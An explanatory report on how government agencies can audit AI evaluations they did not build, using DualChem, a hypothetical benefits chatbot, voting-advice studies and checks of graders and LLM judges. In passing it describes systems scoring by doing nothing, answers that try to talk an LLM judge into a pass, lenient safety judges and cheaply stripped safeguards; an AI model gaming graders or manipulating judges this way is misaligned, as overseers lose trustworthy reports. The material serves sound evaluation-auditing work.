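# How public bodies can verify an AI evaluation method before adopting it, and what makes evaluations easier to audit

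## Why public bodies need to check evaluations they did not build

An AI evaluation is a test that turns the behaviour of an AI system into a result, usually a number. Governments use these results when they buy AI products, supervise the companies that develop them, and try to judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. They often rely on tests written by companies, contractors, university groups or other countries' institutes. Verifying an evaluation means checking the test itself rather than the AI system, to find out whether the test does what its builder says and suits the public body's purpose.

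### From one question to a reported score

An evaluation method is the procedure that produces a score. It has more parts than are visible in the score, and following a single question through the procedure shows what they are. DualChem is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. It consists of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI, an American company that sells data and testing services. One of its items (single questions or tasks) might concern how to synthesise a protein, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

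In a typical method, the builder writes such an item and decides what a correct answer must contain. Software puts the item in a prompt, which may include instructions on the answer's format, and sends it to the model with chosen settings, such as a length limit. If the model is allowed to search the web or run code, additional software called the scaffold provides those tools and lets the model work in several steps. A grader, which may be a chemist, a program or a second language model (an LLM judge), marks the model's output by comparing it with the reference answer. A log records the input, the output and the mark. An analyst combines all the marks into the figure that people quote. A written procedure, the protocol, fixes these steps in advance.

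The stage just before that last figure is rarely on view, but the Stanford AIMS Lab's *ChemCoTBench* page displays it for another chemistry benchmark. It is a grid with a row for each model and a column for each item, holding 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one and a blank where there is no result. For a model with marks x₁ to xₙ on n items, the usual headline figure is the average of its row:

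accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

On a 600-item benchmark marked this way, 67% means about 402 correct answers. Even this simple score involves choices, such as how to treat missing results. The Stanford grid covers two models and 1,144 items, and 79% of its cells have a result. Suppose a model has results for 79% of the items and is right on 60% of those. Its accuracy is 60% if the analyst ignores the blanks, and about 47% if the analyst counts them as failures. Refusals cause a similar problem on questions about dangerous chemistry, since a model that declines to answer may know the answer.

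An audit of an evaluation is an examination of its method and records by someone who did not build it. To check the test, the auditor keeps the model fixed and rewords the questions, brings in another grader, and recalculates the average to see whether the result changes. This is easily confused with checking a model, which means comparing models on a fixed test, because both produce scores. A model can score well on a flawed test, and running that test on more models will not fix the flaws.

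### DualChem and the office behind it

Scale built DualChem under an agreement with a small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency. The office began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 Biden executive order (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By June 2025, the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Frazier, Knight and Patja, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*, 2025). On 29 September 2026, the president signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

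The agreement dates from February 2025 and lets the government and a private company collaborate on research and development. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, told FedScoop that Scale asked which area of national security to start with and the government chose chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), the announcement by Scale's research lead, reports that CAISI and other government experts contributed to the scope and the scheme for sorting questions. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them before they were included. Scale then tested just over 30 models. DualChem is intended for government agencies that need to judge a model's risk.

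DualChem's questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could serve legitimate research or someone who means harm. Models answered about 50% of them correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. In a separate comparison, the scores of people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry rose from roughly 32% to roughly 48% with a language model's help. Sehwag also reports that models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and that their ratings of risk severity agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

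So one benchmark has produced several different kinds of results. Accuracy is about what a model knows, the comparison with human participants is about what it adds to a person's own knowledge, and the refusal findings are about its safeguards. An agency that takes only the 67% from the benchmark has already decided what it wants to know, perhaps without noticing.

### How public bodies come to depend on outside tests

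Public bodies most commonly encounter evaluations they did not build when they buy AI systems. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that US federal agencies are among the largest buyers of AI for health care, logistics, critical infrastructure and defence, and that they also buy the assistants that now come with office software. Jake Taylor, who helped found the NIST office and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants agencies to demand that each system they buy come with evidence of which constraints were checked, by what method, and with what uncertainty. A purchasing office that followed this advice would receive results from tests it did not run, and would need a way to judge which were reliable.

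Public bodies that supervise AI companies face the same dependence more acutely, because the company they supervise may have designed the test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. Article 92 allows the EU's AI Office to conduct evaluations itself or have independent experts do so on its behalf. A Code of Practice adds detail on how providers can meet their duties.

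Few other governments have anything as firm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, which leaves out the United States and China. It covers assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction surveyed had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. Nearly all the public evaluation bodies in the survey lacked the power to act on their findings. Such a body probably cannot compel a test's builder to hand over test items, code or logs, but it can make them a condition of using the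 test, and it has the most leverage before adoption.

National security work also leads public bodies to seek outside help with evaluations. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, including those related to chemical weapons. Its mandate, described on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. Axios reported that agreements announced in May 2026 let the government test models before their public release. Testing also requires evaluations to run on the models, and the office has looked to industry for these. It had earlier chosen Scale as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation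 with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes how the company, which also develops AI models, is helping to develop shared evaluation frameworks, datasets and workflows.

### The case for checking, and the case for trusting the builder

Public bodies need to check evaluations they did not build because governments act on the results, so an error in a test can harm companies and the public. Paskov and colleagues note that in the EU, a bad evaluation result could plausibly lead the AI Office to request safety measures, have a model taken off the market or, in extreme cases, fine the provider. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Models above its threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for access to them up to 30 days before the first release to selected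 partners.

Builders also have their own aims. An academic group may want a benchmark that spreads out models' scores in a publication, but that benchmark may not answer an agency's question. In a February 2024 press release, Scale AI listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the organisations that use its services, so it earns money from firms whose models are obvious candidates for its tests. It also has an interest in the success of its first government benchmark. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build more of them in any domain the government cares about. Nothing suggests that Scale tilted DualChem in anyone's favour, but a public body cannot assume that a builder's interests match its own, and a builder acting in good faith can still make mistakes.

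A headline score does not show mistakes in the evaluation behind it. If 30 of 600 reference answers were wrong, a model's score could be off by as much as five percentage points. Graders can also make mistakes. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated grader used to mark step-by-step laboratory instructions written by a language model. The results indicated that the model could give relevant instructions, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions about how well it worked. They published that reservation, but a ministerial briefing that contained only the score would leave it out.

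DualChem is a smaller example. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a language model could help a novice, but the participants whose scores rose from 32% to 48% had degrees in chemistry. The result may still be informative about novices, but that needs an argument, and a reader who sees only the 16-point rise has no reason to ask for one.

Finally, the public body has to answer for what it decides. The builder agrees. Fenkell said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. An agency probably could not analyse the results without knowing how the test works.

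The argument also applies when a government agency builds the evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies it to the classified cyber benchmark, for which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article argues that without a qualified outsider involved, nobody is in a position to catch errors.

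One practical objection is that agencies are small, testing is difficult, and a government that has found a competent builder should let it get on with the work. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). When Scale AI became an authorised evaluator, it argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, at great cost and too slowly to meet demand. The company has since proposed a permanent arrangement in which outside evaluators build the benchmarks, run the tests and deliver the findings, while agencies contribute expertise and interpret the results. Taylor's account of the office's early days gives the objection some support. He says the original team was excellent but had neither the money nor the access to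 work alongside the leading developers.

The objection is right that it would be wasteful for every agency to write its own 600 chemistry questions, and most would write worse ones. But checking an evaluation is a smaller job than building one. A government chemist who could never have assembled DualChem can still read a sample of its items and say whether the reference answers are correct. An agency without even that much expertise can use outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as assessors for the cyber benchmark, since they already have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on developers for funding. It acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable.

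A builder's reputation is worth something, but a public body also needs evidence about the particular test. It helps that people at Scale and the AI Safety Institute know each other. Christina Knight, who led safety evaluations at Scale in 2025, had been a senior policy adviser at the institute, as Frazier and colleagues mention. Yet a good record in testing software engineering is very little evidence that an answer key in synthetic chemistry is correct. Scale has also signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Scale AI, 2025), and if several governments came to trust the same builder because the others did, one undetected flaw could mislead all of them. An agency elsewhere cannot simply rely on CAISSI's involvement either, because the office has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in November 2026.

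### Four properties to look for

In 2024, when no quality standards existed for evaluations of general-purpose AI, Paskov and colleagues proposed four properties that such evaluations should have. They offered these as a starting point for discussion, not a complete list.

Internal validity is the degree to which a result is true within the test setting and does not come from flaws in the method. In some research, rewording the questions or restructuring the test changed the results substantially. Even with the same set-up, results on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, varied noticeably over ten runs. A check of DualChem's internal validity would include rewording the questions, and separately rerunning them unchanged, to see whether the best model still scores near 67%.

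External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but the tests did not account for the fact that anyone can cheaply strip the model's safeguards with a little further training. The result could be accurate for the model as Meta released it and still be a poor guide to the danger. Paskov and colleagues place construct validity under external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability, tendency or risk it is said to measure.

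A result is reproducible if the same data, code, methods and conditions produce it again. The builder therefore has to release the data, code and methods, securely where necessary, and document the conditions in detail, including the hardware and software libraries. The paper accepts that some evaluations cannot meet this requirement, but says the builder should justify the exception. A reproducible result can still be wrong, since a faulty answer key will produce the same wrong score every time.

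An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run and assess it on different machines without rebuilding it. Shared software helps, such as Inspect, a free-standing testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. For DualChem, the obstacle is more likely to be access than software. Scale withholds the questions so that models cannot learn them in advance, and another institute would need to be given access to run the benchmark.

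## Does the evaluation measure what the public body needs to know?

An evaluation can give the same score every time, on any institute's machines, and still have little bearing on an agency's decision. Its relevance depends on its construct validity (whether it measures the right thing) and its external validity (whether it does so equally well under other conditions). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the two separately because a test may have the first without the second.

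### From the decision to the items

A hypothetical agency that pays housing, disability and unemployment benefits wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer claimants' questions. A contractor offers a test of 400 multiple-choice questions on benefits law, with four options each, and reports that the chatbot's model answers 352 (88%) correctly.

The agency should write down the decision it has to make before it looks at the score. "Should we let the public use the chatbot from April, for all three benefits, without a caseworker checking its replies?" is a better question than "Is the chatbot good enough?", which is too vague. The first question specifies who will use the chatbot and for which benefits, so the agency can work out what harm a mistake could do. A claimant who acts on wrong advice may miss a deadline or have to repay money.

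The next step is to name the construct. "Knowledge of benefits law" would fit the contractor's test, but the decision depends on something closer to "giving claimants correct advice that they can act on". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluations, describes this as moving from a background concept to a systematised one, meaning a definition precise enough for someone to design a test and check it. The agency can then break the definition into parts that a person could observe:

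- knowing the current rules
- asking for facts the claimant has left out, such as whether a partner lives in the home
- applying the rules to those facts, including any arithmetic
- explaining what the claimant should do, and by when
- recognising a question that needs a caseworker

Two caseworkers now compare the test questions with this list. Suppose they find that 310 questions ask what a rule says and 90 describe a claimant and ask which rule applies. Every description contains all the relevant facts, so the model never needs to request more. No question requires an explanation, and "refer this to a caseworker" is never the right answer. The test covers knowledge of the rules well and their application partly, but leaves out the rest of the list.

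The caseworkers should also compare subjects. Say the helpline's records show that 35% of enquiries are about a change of circumstances, such as a new job, but only 20 of the 400 questions are. The model got 12 of those 20 right (60%) and 340 of the other 380 (89.5%). Weighting the two figures by their share of real enquiries gives:

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 89.5% ≈ 79%

About nine points of the headline score came from the contractor's choice of subjects. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the agency needs more questions about changes of circumstances.

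Finally, the agency writes down what even a perfect score would not show. For this chatbot, that includes whether it asks for missing facts, whether claimants understand it, and whether its answers will still be right after the rules change. It is best to do this before seeing any scores, since officials who have seen a high score may be reluctant to list its limits.

### Kinds of evidence

Comparing a test's items with the parts of the construct gives evidence of content validity, meaning how well the test covers the construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual failure as a test that covers only the easily measured part of the construct. The contractor's test has this problem because an answer key is much easier to write for a rule than for a conversation.

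Agreement with other measures of the same thing is also evidence, but it is easy to overrate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and a benchmark for something else should rank them differently. But benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. When the researchers separated multiple-choice questions, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by an LLM judge, sharing a format predicted agreement more strongly than sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

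BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, shows how a test can be mislabelled. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The study found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks, so an agency that used it to check for bias could end up rewarding general ability. However, the study's categories are broad, and weak agreement among safety benchmarks may mean that a concept such as bias has several distinct parts, not that the tests are bad.

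A second multiple-choice law test with similar results would therefore give the benefits agency little new evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that measures can agree because they share a bias, so agreement counts as evidence only if there is also a good explanation of why they capture the intended property. It would be more useful to compare how several chatbots rank on the law test with how they rank on conversations that specialists have marked.

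The agency can also check whether the test separates groups it already knows to differ. Experienced benefits advisers should outscore new recruits. If they do not, the test is probably measuring something other than skill in advising. But a test that separates people properly may still mislead about models, because an adviser who knows the rules has usually also learned to talk to claimants, while a language model may have learned only the rules. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a similar complaint from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that professional exams overemphasise what language models are good at. The agency could therefore compare systems as well as people, for example by testing the chatbot once with this year's rules and once with last year's. If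 both versions get the same score, the test cannot show whether the advice is up to date.

The most direct evidence that an evaluation measures what the public body needs to know is that its scores predict what happens in real use. Benefits advice is well suited to this check because a specialist with the case file can usually work out what the right advice would have been.

### What the 88% supports

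The contractor's result supports some claims about the chatbot and leaves others open.

| Claim | Does the score support it? | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model can pick the right rule from four options | Yes, for the subjects tested and if the answer key is sound | None of a new kind |
| The model can state the rule without seeing options | Partly: a model that knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 88% | The same questions without the options |
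| The chatbot gives claimants correct advice | No | Marked conversations based on real enquiries |
| The advice will stay correct when the rules change | No | A new run with updated questions after each change |
| Claimants do better with the chatbot than without it | No | A trial that compares claimants with and without access |

Marking test conversations would do most to close the gap. The agency could draw 200 past enquiries at random from its helpline records and remove personal details. A tester would play each claimant on the actual web page, using the claimant's own wording and giving further facts only when the chatbot asked for them. Two benefits specialists would independently mark every conversation and note which errors could cost the claimant money. Suppose the chatbot obtained the decisive facts in 70% of conversations, chose the right rule in 88% of those, and gave wrong advice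 in all the others. Only about 62% of claimants (0.70 × 0.88) would get correct advice, even though the model scored 88% on the law test.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team used a similar design to evaluate 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% to 43.2%, depending on the chatbot. Those models are now old, but the design would also work for benefits advice.

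The claimant's wording matters because models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same clinical information as if it came from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many offered clinicians something like a professional consultation but gave lay users hedged, simplified advice. Models could likewise answer a benefits question more fully when it is worded like a law exam question than when it comes from a worried tenant.

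A trial with claimants would be slower and more expensive, but realistic. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions. That result does not show whether the public should use a chatbot without a caseworker, because caseworkers can spot some bad answers that a claimant would follow.

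### How often builders supply this evidence

Agencies should not expect a builder to have done all this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check so far of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. The search began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded how each article defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

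| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks for something similar | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

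Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than two-thirds of the articles did not compare the test with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison the benefits agency most needs.

These figures describe what articles reported. A benchmark may be clearly defined and still measure the wrong thing, or be sound despite a poor write-up. Most articles had a single main reviewer, and agreement on the 46 that two people reviewed was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as Scale's DualChem, so the percentages may not hold for the tests that contractors offer to governments.

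The paper also turns its eight recommendations into a checklist and suggests that test builders publish their answers, with a reason for each item they skip. An agency could ask for the same before it considers a test. Bean and colleagues applied the recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They judged it generally valid for grade-school maths, but wanted more clarity where people take its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. They also point out that the AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so success on its questions would not predict how a model handles larger ones. The benefits test could have the same gap if it used round figures for rents and wages.

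Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications criticizing benchmarks, dated from 2014 to 2024. They started with well-cited papers and followed the references and later citations. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. In one case they describe, a model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that contained drains.

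The authors selected papers for being critical, so their review shows how benchmarks fail but not how often, though its advice to regulators is still useful. The authors, whose views are not the Commission's official position, conclude that benchmarks cannot yet provide the main assurance that policymakers want, and that citation counts are a poor guide to which ones to trust. They want standard methods for deciding whether a benchmark is trustworthy for a practical use, and think regulators may not need standard benchmarks.

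### A dispute over voting advice

In autumn 2026, a test of AI answers about voting led to a public argument about external validity. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to question seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The nonprofit's founder describes the work in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as their questions, to reflect what voters look for. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

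NPR reported the results on 2 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface developers use to send prompts to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

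Anthropic's objection applies to the claim that a voter who opens Claude's website will get a wrong answer one time in three, not to the result for the set-up that the researchers tested. The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of evidence, but "comparable" could mean anything from near-identical error rates to a general resemblance. An election authority that wanted to rely on the test should ask how many questions the comparison covered, whether both versions could search the web, whether the team ran them at the same time, and whether the people marking the answers knew which version had produced them. It should also ask which products the team reached through an API, because if some answers came from APIs and others from web pages, the ranking of products would partly reflect how the team accessed them.

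Independent research supports asking these questions but does not settle them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the two routes often ranked the systems differently. Adding approximate copies of the hidden instructions that chatbot companies use on their websites did not close the accuracy gap.

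These results support Anthropic's point that the route matters, but they give no reason to expect its website to be more accurate. However, Wang and colleagues used general benchmarks, turned off web search where they could, and told Gemini not to use it. Current information may matter far more for voting deadlines, which change, than for school maths. The study also could not confirm that each company ran exactly the same model behind both routes.

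The result can also go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, warns that companies often update models silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, so the October figures might not describe the product in November.

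In 2024, experts rated half of several AI models' answers to election questions inaccurate. Meta responded that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not one the public would use to ask such questions. The experts pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) that public chatbots were running on Llama 2.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate study by the research organisation ISD, found that 6% of responses to general questions in English were outdated and 6% were inaccurate, a total close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. ISD counted all of these responses as ones that could meaningfully mislead users, which gives 12% against the nonprofit's 5.9%. The tests covered different questions and products, but they also used different definitions. The nonprofit counted only errors that could lead to a specific mistake, such as going to vote on the wrong day. An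 authority deciding whether to issue a public warning would need to choose between those definitions before quoting either number.

Neither figure measures the effect on voters, which also depends on where they would otherwise have looked for information. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) review cites an experiment in which people researching political issues learned as much with a chatbot as with Google Search. The experiment covered issues such as immigration and climate change, where people can still learn something from a partly wrong answer, but a voter who is given the wrong registration deadline may be unable to vote.

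### How much evidence is enough

Some critics would consider this checking futile because nobody can fully show construct validity. Abilities and risks are abstract, so there is no direct standard to compare a test with. Agreement with another benchmark helps only if that benchmark is valid, and Desai and colleagues note that few, if any, have been validated. Outcomes to compare test results with are sometimes unavailable too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests for signs that AI agents could escape human control, but leaves out comparison with a validated standard because none exists. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless or misleading.

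*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that validity has to be shown for a particular claim and use, so an agency does not need to prove a test valid for every purpose. If the benefits agency only wants to cut a list of ten chatbots to three, the law test may be enough, provided that each chatbot has the same access to the rules as it would on the website. If caseworkers will check every reply, the agency needs some evidence from real enquiries and evidence that caseworkers notice mistakes. If claimants will use the chatbot alone, the agency needs the marked conversations. At 100,000 conversations a year, a harmful error rate of 2% would mean 2,000 claimants with bad advice.

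This reply works well for benefits because the agency can observe the outcome and correct course. In practice, though, a test that was good enough for a shortlist can end up in a briefing as proof that the chatbot is safe to launch. The agency can guard against this by recording the permitted use next to the score and repeating the check whenever the use changes.

The critics have a stronger case when a test tries to measure something broad and the feared outcome is rare or catastrophic. An agency cannot wait for chemical attacks to find out whether a test predicted them, so the evidence that a test works is especially weak for the most harmful outcomes. The agency should therefore draw narrower conclusions from the results. It might accept that a model answers certain chemistry questions as well as a trained chemist, and investigate further for that reason, but it should not treat a low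 score on the same test as proof that the model is safe.

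## Checking the tasks, the grading and the software

Suppose the contractor accepts that its multiple-choice test left out most of what claimants need, and replaces it with 300 simulated enquiries. In each, a second language model plays a claimant, and the chatbot can ask questions, open a mock case file, change the claimant's record or refer the case to a caseworker. A program compares the final record with the correct one, and an LLM judge decides whether the advice was right. This test is much more relevant to the agency's decision, but it has more parts, and a fault in any of them will affect the score.

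*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for such a test. Task validity means that a system can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the mark correctly shows whether the system completed the task. An enquiry that nobody could answer from the mock case file breaks the first condition, and a judge that passes wrong advice breaks the second. The researchers based a checklist on these conditions for tests of AI agents, systems that use tools over several steps, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Eight were published with no mention of weaknesses in their design.

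An agency can look for such faults with a functional check, which means trying out the parts of an evaluation to see whether they work as the builder says.

### Reading and solving items

The check starts with a caseworker reading a sample of tasks and their reference answers to find unclear wording, missing facts and answers they know are wrong. The agency should draw the sample at random, because examples chosen by the builder are likely to be its best. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. One question is about what sort of building a painting was made for, and the reference answer is "royal palace". The painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, a fresco in a Florentine convent. Most people would miss a mistake that an art historian would notice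 at once, so the readers need to know the subject.

If a share p of the tasks is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n tasks contains at least one faulty task is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 30 tasks has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty task if one task in ten is faulty, but only a 45% chance if one in fifty is. Finding no faults in the sample is therefore good evidence that faults aren't widespread, but only weak evidence that there are no scattered ones.

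Caseworkers should also solve some tasks themselves before they see the answers, using only what the chatbot would have. This exposes requirements that the builder forgot to state. One task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, involves setting up a Windows 3.11 emulator so that other programs can send it keystrokes. The automatic tests check for the control channel at one file path, which the instructions never mention, so a competent administrator could follow all the instructions and still fail. Someone who read the instructions alongside the reference solution might miss the problem, because the solution makes the path look obvious.

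Solving tasks by hand is slow, and it will not reveal a mistaken assumption that the caseworkers share with the builder. Some tasks may also be too hard for anyone at the agency. For these, Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver, a script that carries out the correct solution. If the script fails, the task, the grader or the solution is wrong. If it passes, the agency knows that one solution works, but the grader might still reject other correct ones.

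### Giving the grader known answers

The agency can then leave the chatbot out and send the grader answers that its own staff have written.

| Answer sent to the grader | Correct mark | What a different mark would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | Pass | The grader does not work at all |
| The same advice in other words, or with "1,200" written as "1200" | Pass | The grader is marking wording or format |
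| "You are not entitled", when the claimant is entitled | Fail | The grader looks for a word and ignores "not" |
| The right rule with a deadline one month too late | Fail | The grader overlooks small but costly errors |
| A list of every possible outcome | Fail | A system can score without choosing |
| Wrong advice, plus a note asking the judge to pass it | Fail | A system can talk the judge into a pass |
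| Nothing | Fail | A system can score without doing anything |

The check in the last row is worth running even though it may look obvious, because popular benchmarks have failed it. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks only that the agent has left the bookings unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an LLM judge accepted empty replies as correct on tasks that had no answer.

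The benefits test would have the same weakness on any task where the claimant's record should not change. The contractor could fix this by also requiring the chatbot to open the case file and explain why no change is needed.

Testing a grader against known answers reveals only the faults that someone thinks to test for. KernelBench tests how well models write small programs for graphics chips, and checks each program by running it on random numbers. The shape of the data never changed, so programs that would have failed on other shapes passed. This inflated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. An agency that tested the grader with new numbers in the same shapes would have missed this fault.

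### Comparing an LLM judge with people

A program that compares two records makes the same mistake every time, so a few well-chosen answers can expose it. An LLM judge is harder to check because it may be right about most advice but wrong about one kind, or mark the same conversation differently if run twice. The agency therefore needs to compare the judge's marks with those people give on a large number of real outputs.

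In this invented example, the judge marks whether the advice in each conversation contained an error that could cost the claimant money. Two benefits specialists could independently mark the same 200 conversations without seeing the judge's marks. If the specialists often disagree, the marking instructions are probably too vague, and the contractor should rewrite them before anyone concludes that the judge is inaccurate. If they mostly agree, they settle their remaining differences and the agency compares the agreed marks with the judge's.

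| | Judge found a harmful error | Judge found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists found a harmful error | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Specialists found none | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The judge agreed with the specialists on 184 of the 200 conversations (92%) but missed 12 of the 20 harmful errors (60%). Overall agreement was high despite these misses because harmful errors are rare. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed with the specialists 90% of the time. The judge also understated how common harmful errors were, flagging them in 6% of conversations when the specialists found them in 10%.

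The agency should therefore ask for the miss rate (12 of 20, or 60%) and the false-alarm rate (4 of 180, or 2.2%) separately. If both rates stay the same, it can use them to correct later results:

true error rate = (rate the judge reports − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

If the judge later flags harmful errors in 8% of a new batch, the corrected estimate is (0.08 − 0.022) / (1 − 0.60 − 0.022), or about 15%. This correction could be badly wrong for a different chatbot, because its mistakes might be easier or harder for the judge to detect. Twenty harmful errors are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The specialists could write more conversations with deliberate errors, as long as they use these only to estimate the miss rate, because the enlarged set would no longer resemble real enquiries. If the contractor adjusts the judge's instructions after seeing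 the disagreements, the agency should test the new version on conversations the contractor has not seen.

An international network of public AI institutes made this kind of comparison in 2025, in its third joint testing exercise. In the part led by Singapore, two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people marked the same records. According to *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, one judge differed from the human annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, which makes an agent look safer than it is.

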